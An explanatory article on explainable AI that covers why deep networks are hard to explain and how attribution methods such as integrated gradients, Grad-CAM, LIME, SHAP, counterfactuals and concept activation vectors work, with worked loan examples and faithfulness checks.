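# Explaining deep neural networks to people: why the explanations still fall short

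## What would it mean to explain a network with hundreds of layers?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, into an output by passing numbers through a long series of steps called layers. The rules that the layers apply come from training, not from a programmer. During training, software runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until most outputs are close to the desired ones. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a network gave a particular output.

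### Inside a layer

A layer consists of many small units, called neurons, that all do the same kind of calculation. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a bias, and then applies a nonlinear function to the total. One common choice, the ReLU, turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive total as it is. For example, a ReLU neuron with inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2 has a total of 1.5 − 2 + 0.2 = −0.3, so it outputs 0.

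Raising the first input from 3 to 3.5 still gives a negative total, so the output stays at 0. If the second input were 1, the same rise would lift the output from 0.7 to 0.95. How much the first input matters therefore depends on the second. The nonlinear function causes this dependence. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and a person could read each input's importance from its weight.

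Weights and biases stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that a layer produces for one particular input are its activations, and they differ from input to input. Most very deep networks also have skip connections, links that add a layer's input to its output. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021) gives the formula for one layer of such a network as

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \delta_k\,\sigma(A_k h_k + b_k)$$

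Here $h_k$ is the list of activations that enters the layer, $A_k$ contains the weights, $b_k$ contains the biases, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $\delta_k$ is a learned quantity that scales the result. The $h_k$ by itself after the equals sign is the skip connection, which carries the old activations through unchanged, so the layer only adds a correction to them.

Skip connections made today's depths practical. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The deeper network did worse, mislabelling 28.54% of the validation images against 27.94% for the shallower one. It could have matched the shallower network by copying its layers and having the extra ones pass their input through unchanged, but training failed to find that solution. With skip connections,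 a layer passes its input through whenever its weights are near zero, and the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. The same team measured how strongly each layer altered the signal and found that individual layers tend to alter it less in deeper networks with skip connections. The number of layers is therefore at best a rough guide to how much there is to explain.

### Which networks have hundreds of layers

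The number of layers also depends on what is counted. The image classifier ResNet-152, from the same paper by He and colleagues, has 152 layers with weights: one at the start, one at the end, and 50 blocks of three in between. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) counts skip connections instead and gives the same network a depth of 50.

Language models raise the same difficulty. They use the transformer design, which also has skip connections, as *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) notes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3.1 405B model, lists 126 layers, which *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists as transformer blocks. Each block has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other positions in the text, followed by a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each position separately. *1000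 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) says that Llama 3 has hundreds of layers, which is true of the largest model only if each sublayer is counted as a layer.

Researchers have trained networks with about a thousand layers. Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals using networks of up to 1,024 layers, in a field where two to five is typical. With 4 layers, their humanoid fell or threw itself toward the target, and with 256 it learned to vault a wall. He and colleagues had earlier trained an image classifier with 1,202 layers. It did worse on new images than their 110-layer version, which they attributed to overfitting, meaning the network had matched its small training set too closely.

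| Network | Whole blocks | Layers or sublayers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 152 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 252 |
| Deepest network of Wang and colleagues | 256 | 1,024 |
| Deepest network of He and colleagues | 600 | 1,202 |

Companies behind the leading closed models often do not publish how many layers their networks have, so outsiders cannot say how deep the most widely used networks are.

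### A complete record that explains nothing

Anyone who has a network's weights can write down everything it computed. For ResNet-152, the record for a single photograph contains 11.3 billion multiplications and additions. Checking one per second without a break would take a person about 358 years. For every token (a word or piece of a word), Llama 3.1 405B passes 16,384 numbers from each of its 126 blocks to the next. That makes about two million activations per token, not counting those computed inside the blocks.

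A printout of all a network's weights and activations has the merit of being true. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) accept that such a list comes from the process that produced the decision, but they judge it "neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful" for all but trivial problems. Nguyen (2026), of Google DeepMind, similarly writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that neural networks are "structurally transparent", specified entirely in mathematics and code, yet researchers do not understand their inner workings.

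Size is only part of the difficulty. A litre of gas has far more parts than any network, yet physicists describe it well with pressure and temperature. Nguyen argues that deep learning lacks reliable intermediate descriptions of this sort. Molecules have chemical formulae and electrons have mass and spin, but activation number 7,311 in block 60 has no label, and what the network has learned to detect may be spread over thousands of such numbers. Nguyen also suggests that some of these computations may have no short description that a person could understand. This is still a conjecture, and researchers who look for meaningful patterns among the activations are in effect betting that it is wrong.

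Even a readable record of a system's reasoning can fail to explain it. The AI programs of earlier decades reasoned with rules and symbols that people could more or less read, and could list the steps they had taken. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, recall that those lists still fell short of what users needed. Miller (2017) gives a reason in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. Extracting and displaying a chain of causes identifies what caused a result, but explaining the result also requires someone to pick out the causes that answer the listener's question, and that question is often unclear.

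### Three things that "why" can mean

Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan and the applicant asks why.

An applicant who has been refused may want to know which parts of her application changed the score, and how their effects passed through the network's layers. The only way to find out is to examine the network's own calculations.

A bank customer may want to know what would have changed the network's decision. Sheh and Monteath phrase this question as "How far would I need to move this attribute to change your decision?" The bank can easily check an answer such as "an income 3,000 euros higher" by running the network again with the new figure, but the answer doesn't explain how the layers produced the decision.

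Or she may want to know whether the refusal is right, that is, whether she would fail to repay. That depends on her finances and the economy, so inspecting the network's activations cannot establish it. Miller uses "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that XAI explanations generally concern "how a model works, not how the world works".

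People switch between these questions without noticing. Suppose the network gives great weight to how often an applicant has moved house. Even if that describes the computation accurately, and one fewer move would have secured the loan, it does not follow that moving house makes people default. Moving and defaulting may only have been correlated in the bank's old records, in which case an applicant who stays put for a year will raise her score without becoming better able to repay. A refusal can also be correct for reasons the network did not use.

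### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Nguyen cites a study in which image classifiers were much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than on a beach. If such a classifier labels a picture "cow" mainly because of the green background, an explanation that mentions horns and hooves will be plausible but unfaithful, while one that mentions the grass will be faithful but strike most people as a mistake.

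Sheh and Monteath point out that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point, but only one matches the process that produced the decision. They warn that users may be unable to tell whether an explanation matches that process or only fits the decision.

One broad strategy is post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a model's output after training, using a method separate from the model. The best-known post-hoc methods score each input feature, such as a pixel or an applicant's income, for its contribution to the output. The other strategy is to use an interpretable model, whose decision rule a person can follow directly. Miller gives the example of a system that sorts pictures of small animals using a simple table of body parts, which yields a rule of three questions. An animal with eight legs is a spider, and one with six legs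 and a stinger is a bee. Of the rest, those with five eyes are flies and those with two are beetles. The explanation is automatically faithful to the model because it is the rule the model uses.

Afroogh and colleagues think post-hoc explanation of a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, is close to self-contradictory. They argue that an explanation matching the model perfectly and completely would be the model itself, so any real post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument depends heavily on the word "completely". An explanation such as "The grass raised the score for cow" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything the network did, and researchers can test it by removing the grass from the image. The argument does show that somebody has to test a post-hoc explanation, because nothing guarantees that it is faithful.

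Some researchers put other goals ahead of faithfulness. Sheh and Monteath think that when a household robot surprises its owner, an explanation the owner will understand and accept may be better than a true one. Miller observes that a less likely but more convincing explanation could work better if the aim is to win a person's trust. He adds that the explainer and the listener then want different things. This is a serious concession because a company that sells an AI product nearly always wants its customers' trust.

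### What people look for in an explanation

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other, and criticized most researchers in explainable AI for relying on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Their expertise may even make that intuition less reliable, because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

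His most important finding is that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was leaving it shut, but a bad one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. Contrast can also make the explainer's job easier. An explainer can say why the system labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" by mentioning only the six legs, whereas explaining why it chose "beetle" at all would also mean going through the stinger and the eyes. Classifiers suit this form of question because they usually compute a score for every label, so one can ask what pushed one score above another.

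To answer a "why" question with a contrast, the software has to know which alternative the person has in mind. Using "rather than anything else" as the alternative does not help, because answering that means listing all the causes. Some philosophers also doubt that every "why" question implies a contrast. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people who ask out of curiosity may want the whole causal story, and that contrasts belong mostly to questions about something unexpected.

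People also expect explanations to be selective. They rarely want the complete cause of an event and settle for one or two causes, chosen with predictable biases. An adult can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang. Statistical regularities are poor choices. Hearing that nearly all eight-legged animals in the training pictures were labeled "spider" will not satisfy many people unless they are also told what causes the regularity. Finally, explanation is social. A good explainer works from a guess about what the listener already believes, and the two may go back and forth.

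Choosing which facts to include in an explanation creates tension between the psychology of the listener and faithfulness to the model. For a model with 405 billion weights, there are more true statements about any output than anyone could list. An explainer who picks the ones a listener already expects can mislead the listener without saying anything false.

These findings are more certain than their application to machines. In one experiment that Miller describes, cameras tracked people's eyes as they judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate, and their gaze traced the path the second ball would have taken without the collision. That is good evidence about how people reason about colliding balls, but for AI, Miller relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so will expect human-style explanations from them. Nguyen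 objects that the usual vocabulary of beliefs, desires and intentions does not readily fit these systems. Both the argument and the objection may well be right, in which case people will keep asking for explanations that networks are poorly suited to support.

### How explainable AI became a field

Researchers have worked on explaining AI programs since the 1970s. According to Afroogh and colleagues, the subject became a formal field of research through a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), issued that August, described the problem as partly a result of AI's success. It said that older programs could show their steps but worked poorly in the real world, and that the machine-learning systems that replaced them worked better but were more opaque. The programme aimed to help the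 "end user", such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a computer's recommendation, to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" these systems.

The call outlined three strategies. Developers could alter deep networks to learn features people can name, build models that are interpretable from the start, or experiment on a finished model from outside and infer a simpler approximation of it. The call also asserted "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate that tension with a graph they describe as notional, so it shows an expected relationship rather than measured data.

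Work began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. The planned tests would compare people who worked with full explanations, partial ones or none, and people who used a standard system that could not produce explanations. They would measure how clear and useful people found an explanation, how well they understood the system, whether they did their task better, and whether they trusted the system to the right degree. Afroogh and colleagues credit the programme with bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream but complain that interpretable models became an afterthought. The call had listed interpretable models as one of its three strategies, so any neglect began later.

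End users are only one audience. Developers want explanations that help them find faults, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation will lead them to fix the wrong thing. Doctors, analysts and other expert users must decide whether to accept each output. A refused applicant needs grounds to contest the decision, or needs to know what change would reverse it. Regulators and accident investigators want the true reason, and for them Sheh and Monteath would accept only explanations drawn from the decision process itself, the kind that deep networks are worst at providing. Afroogh and colleagues find that researchers pursue these incompatible goals under the single label XAI and do not agree on how to measure success.

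## What do the standard explanation methods compute?

Most post-hoc explanations come from a handful of methods. Many of these methods give scores to input features, and these scores are called attributions. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanation methods to statistics. An attribution method summarises a network's behaviour around one input in a short list of numbers, much as an average summarises a large table of data in one number. Either summary can mislead a reader who doesn't know how it was calculated.

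### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input feature changes slightly and the others stay put. In a deep network this rate differs from input to input, but very close to any one image the network behaves almost like a weighted sum, with the gradients as its weights. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, write the score $S_c$ for a class $c$, such as "dog", near a particular image $I_0$ as

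$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $I$ is the list of pixel values, $w$ contains one gradient for each of them, and $b$ is a constant. To get a saliency map, the user chooses a class and little else. The software takes the absolute value of each gradient, keeps the largest one among each pixel's colour channels, and shows the result as a picture. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score the most.

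How sensitive the output is to a feature can differ greatly from how much the feature contributed. When the total input to a ReLU neuron is negative, the gradient is zero for every input, including the one that made the total negative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output depends only on $x$. The outputs of trained networks can flatten in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots an image classifier's output as a black image is gradually turned into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so gradients at the finished photograph don't reflect most of that rise.

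### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, is to collect gradients along the whole climb. The user picks a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The software moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and computes the gradients at each step. It then averages them and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature has moved:

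$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In this formula, $f$ is the network's output, $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

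The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between this output and the baseline's output. Integrated gradients therefore divides that difference among the features. The sum can also be used to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5% of the right total, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

The method has helped developers find faults. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, the method gave several atoms identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the network's design, which never fully combined information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

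They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four corrected versions. Under all four, the user still has to choose a baseline.

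### Grad-CAM

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, some pixel-level methods highlight nearly the same pixels for "cat" as for "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoid this by working with the activations of a late layer instead of the pixels. Their method is for convolutional networks, in which a layer's activations form a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map records where in the image the layer detected one pattern. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score over each map, to measure how much that pattern matters for the class. It then adds up the maps, weighted by those averages, and sets negative totals to zero:

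$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the class score, $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of map $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in a map. Suppose one map detects striped fur and has an average gradient of 0.4 for "tiger cat", while another detects floppy ears and has an average gradient of −0.3. A cell with activations of 2 for fur and 0 for ears scores 0.8. A cell with 0 for fur and 2 for ears scores −0.6, which the method sets to zero.

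The result is a heat map that shows where the evidence for a class lies and omits the evidence against it. The map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so it can show where the cat is but not whether its stripes or its ears led the network to label it a "tiger cat". Users also have to choose a layer. In a ResNet, the maps became much less specific to the class as the researchers moved to earlier layers.

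### LIME

Gradient methods need access to the network's weights, which outsiders often lack. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, only needs to run the model. For a photograph, the software first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the network's score for each copy. Finally it fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are present. Copies that resemble the original count for more:

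$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(\frac{-D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the simple model, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain. $D$ measures how far the copy is from the original, $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with that distance, and $\Omega$ limits $g$ to at most $K$ patches. The weights in $g$ are the explanation. They estimate which parts of this input raise or lower the score, assuming that the effects add.

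For text, the software deletes words instead of greying out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one post's classification gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

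The user of LIME chooses the patches, what replaces them, $D$, $\sigma$, $K$ and the number of copies. LIME cannot explain some behaviour under any settings. For example, no set of patches will reveal that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint. A weighted sum may also fit the model badly even close to the original input, but the software can measure the fit and report it with the explanation.

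### SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Let them join one at a time in a random order, note how much each adds on joining, and average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on this idea, with input features as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds. The score of feature $i$ is

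$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set that joined before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come first. Like integrated gradients, SHAP answers a question about shares of a total, in this case the gap between the actual output and the output when no features are known.

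$v(S)$ is hard to define because a network trained on 20 features cannot run on seven. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over inputs that share the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, instead fill in the missing features from a baseline, and they show how much this changes the scores. For example, suppose a model outputs $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$. In the data, $x = 5$ occurs only when $y = 5$, and this combination is very rare. For the input (5, 5), the output is 25 and the average output is about 2.5. Lundberg and Lee's definition gives $x$ half of the 22.5 difference, because $x = 5$ implies $y = 5$. With a baseline, $x$ gets zero. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude from a nonzero score that it does.

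The user must also choose which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that the same model's scores differ depending on whether they explain its probability, the log-odds (the same probability on another scale) or the final yes/no decision. Sometimes the signs of the scores and the most important feature also change.

An exact calculation runs through every subset of features, and each added feature doubles their number. Software therefore usually approximates. It often fills in missing features with values from the training data, as if the features were independent, and it samples only some of the orders or subsets. Kernel SHAP uses LIME's fitting procedure but replaces LIME's hand-picked weights with

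$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is how many of them are present in the copy. Lundberg and Lee prove that a fit with these weights over all possible copies returns the Shapley values. The weights look odd at first. With ten features, a copy with only one present, or with nine, counts 70 times as much as a copy with five. Copies of this kind isolate what a single feature does alone or as the last to join.

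Deep SHAP saves time by passing scores backwards through the network, layer by layer, but this can change the final scores. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a product of three numbers, all 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. By symmetry, each number should get a score of one third. If the network multiplies the first two numbers and then multiplies the result by the third, Deep SHAP gives them a quarter, a quarter and a half. A network that multiplies them in a different order computes the same function but gets different scores.

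Lundberg and Lee argued that Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy three reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a corrected version that adds a symmetry condition. The proof takes the treatment of missing features as given, so it provides no basis for choosing between the two definitions of $v(S)$.

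### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the higher income that would have won a refused applicant her loan. To find one, the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input:

$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(\tilde{x}) - t\big)^2 + d(x,\tilde{x})$$

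The altered input is $\tilde{x}$ and the desired output is $t$. The first term penalises the difference between the model's output and $t$, and the second penalises the difference between $\tilde{x}$ and the original input $x$. The software raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $t$.

Choosing the distance $d$ takes the most judgement. The same paper tests several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search looked for changes that would bring the prediction up to average. With plain squared distance, it suggested an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which is far outside the range of real grades. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a change that is large for a grade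 average adds relatively little to the squared distance. When the distance instead added up the changes after dividing each by that feature's typical spread, the search left the grade average unchanged and suggested an exam score of 34.9.

For the two black students among the five examples, the suggested changes included being white, which showed that the network's scores depended on race. The suggestions for the white students did not change race, but race may still have affected their scores, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

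On photographs, the same search tends to find an adversarial perturbation, a change that people can barely see but that gives the picture a different label. The altered image is very close to the original but unlike any real photograph, so the search must also stay among realistic images, which are hard to define.

A single counterfactual may be useless to an applicant who cannot make the suggested change. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) therefore presents a tool, DiCE, that offers several at once. DiCE scores a set of suggestions higher when they reach the desired outcome, stay close to the original input and differ from each other. The user sets the balance between these aims. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists DiCE among current tools, alongside CFNOW, which first finds any change that produces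 the desired outcome and then improves it.

### Concept activation vectors

A doctor or a zoologist thinks in concepts such as lesions and stripes, not pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users test a concept of their own. The user collects examples, perhaps 30 pictures of striped things from a search engine, plus a set of random pictures. The software runs the network on both sets, records the activations of one layer, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The direction in which activations move from "random" to "striped" is the concept activation vector, $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ in layer $l$. For a photograph $x$, the effect of the concept on class $k$ is

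$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for the class. A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The final result, called the TCAV score, is the share of zebra photographs with a positive value. If the value is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8, however small the individual effects are.

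The result describes a whole class rather than a single decision, and it depends heavily on the examples and the layer. Any set of pictures, even a random one, will produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. This removes meaningless vectors, but it does not catch mislabelled ones. When they built a vector for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by it, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because of the suits in the example photographs.

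### What the methods cost on a large network

| Method | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | One forward and one partial backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| LIME | One forward pass per altered copy, often thousands |
| SHAP, exact, with one baseline | $2^M$ forward passes for $M$ features |
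| Kernel SHAP | One forward pass per sampled copy and fill-in |
| Counterfactual search | A forward and a backward pass per step, from several starting points |
| Concept activation vector | One pass per picture, plus about 500 small classifiers |

A forward pass runs the network on an input, and a backward pass works back through the layers to compute gradients. One forward pass of ResNet-152 takes 11.3 billion operations, so LIME with 5,000 altered copies of an image takes about 57 trillion. Exact SHAP on 20 patches takes 1,048,576 passes, or about 12 quadrillion operations. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network with LIME. Hardware is much faster now, but the number of passes has not decreased.

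If every pixel counts as a feature, a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and SHAP needs about 10,000 passes to go through them in a single order. Users therefore group pixels into patches or tokens into phrases, and the choice of grouping also affects the scores. A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token has its own probability to explain, so a full account of a long answer takes hundreds of separate explanations.

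### Two loan models with the same scores

Suppose a bank has two models that both use whether an applicant has a steady job and whether she has paid her bills on time. The strict model approves her only if both are true, while the lenient model approves her if at least one is. This applicant has a steady job and has paid her bills on time, so both models approve her. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. The baseline is a person for whom neither is true, so both models would refuse them.

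With two features there are only two orders, so the Shapley values take a minute to work out by hand. Starting from the baseline, make the facts true one at a time and note how much each adds:

| Order | Strict: job | Strict: bills | Lenient: job | Lenient: bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, then bills | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bills, then job | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the strict model, the fact added last makes the difference, while in the lenient model the first one does. Averaging over the orders gives each fact a score of 0.5 in both models. The scores therefore don't show that if the applicant loses her job, the strict model will refuse her and the lenient model will still approve her.

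*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) explains that a Shapley value is the average amount a fact adds to the power of a random group of other facts to secure the outcome. It does not measure whether the outcome would be the same without the fact. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures this by changing one feature alone and counting how often the output changes. By that measure, the job scores 1 in the strict model and 0 in the lenient one.

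A counterfactual would also have separated the models, but it shows only whether a feature changed, not how much the change mattered (*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, 2023). Some of the listed changes may have no effect on the model's output.

### Changing the baseline

We can also compare the same applicant with someone who has a steady job and unpaid bills. The strict model refuses this person too, so the gap to divide is still 1. The job is the same for both people, so it scores 0 and the bills score 1.

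Neither the model nor the applicant has changed, and both sets of scores are correct. The first set explains why the bank approved her rather than a person with neither advantage, and the second explains why it approved her rather than a person with a job who doesn't pay bills. Miller found that people usually have such a contrast in mind when they ask why, and a baseline expresses it in numbers. The new baseline also gives the two models different scores. The lenient model would approve both the applicant and the person she is now compared with, so there is no gap to divide and both its scores are 0.

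The contrast is harder to see with images and medical data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a score of zero to the black parts of a killer whale. This is because the method multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which is zero for a black pixel. In a medical model, a baseline of zero for every feature would include a blood sugar level of zero, which is fatal. If a patient had that level, it would get a score of zero, even if it was the reason the model rated the patient at high risk.

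Other baselines have other problems. A blurred copy of the photograph favours fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Random noise will match some pixels by chance, and those pixels will get scores near zero. The software can average the scores over many random baselines, but someone still has to choose the distribution to draw them from.

### Reading a score correctly

Sundararajan and Najmi consider the freedom to choose a baseline useful. For a refused applicant, they suggest a baseline that shares her age and everything else she cannot change, so that the method attributes the whole score to things she can change, such as finishing high school. They concede that choosing a baseline and keeping it in mind takes extra effort, and that sometimes no baseline is an obvious choice.

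A user who knows which question the method answers and which baseline it uses can read the loan scores correctly. She will take 0.5 and 0.5 as equal shares of the difference between the model's output for her and its output for a person with neither advantage. She will not conclude that she would be refused the loan if she lost her job, and she can ask for a counterfactual to find out.

Bordt and colleagues think this is harder with attributions than with counterfactuals. A counterfactual answers a clear question, whereas attribution methods are all supposed to show which features are "important" but give very different results. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated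 gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

People can easily misread even a number with a precise meaning. Bordt and colleagues give the example of the p-value, which scientists use to judge whether data fit a hypothesis. Trained researchers often mistake it for the probability that the hypothesis is true. Most loan applicants have less training than these researchers, so a bank that sends them "steady job: 0.5" should also state what it compared them with.

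## Do these explanations describe what the network did?

Researchers would ideally check whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the correct explanation, but they usually do not have one. If they did, they would not need an explanation method. Asking experts does not solve this problem. A radiologist can say whether a heat map covers the medically important part of an X-ray, but not whether the network relied on that part.

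*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 44% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly tests whether the explanations are plausible. Nearly a quarter had either assumed the explanations were faithful or not checked.

Researchers can still test an explanation without knowing the whole right answer. They set up a case in which they know one thing that must be true of any faithful explanation, and then check for it.

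### Randomising the weights

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on an ImageNet classifier. They replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output backwards, and made a new map at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

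Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, produced nearly the same picture of a bird whether the weights were learned or random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network. People presumably found such maps convincing because they outline objects neatly.

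With integrated gradients, the signed scores lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird remained visible in the map through many more stages. This happens because the method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which leaves traces of the photograph in the map. Someone who judged the map by eye could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

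*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the task as well as the method. Each image in that study contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and a separate network learned to name each one. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed the sanity check on these tasks.

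A map can change with the network's weights and still be wrong, so passing this test doesn't show that the map is accurate. Maps from some newer methods do pass, including those from an interpretable image network in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

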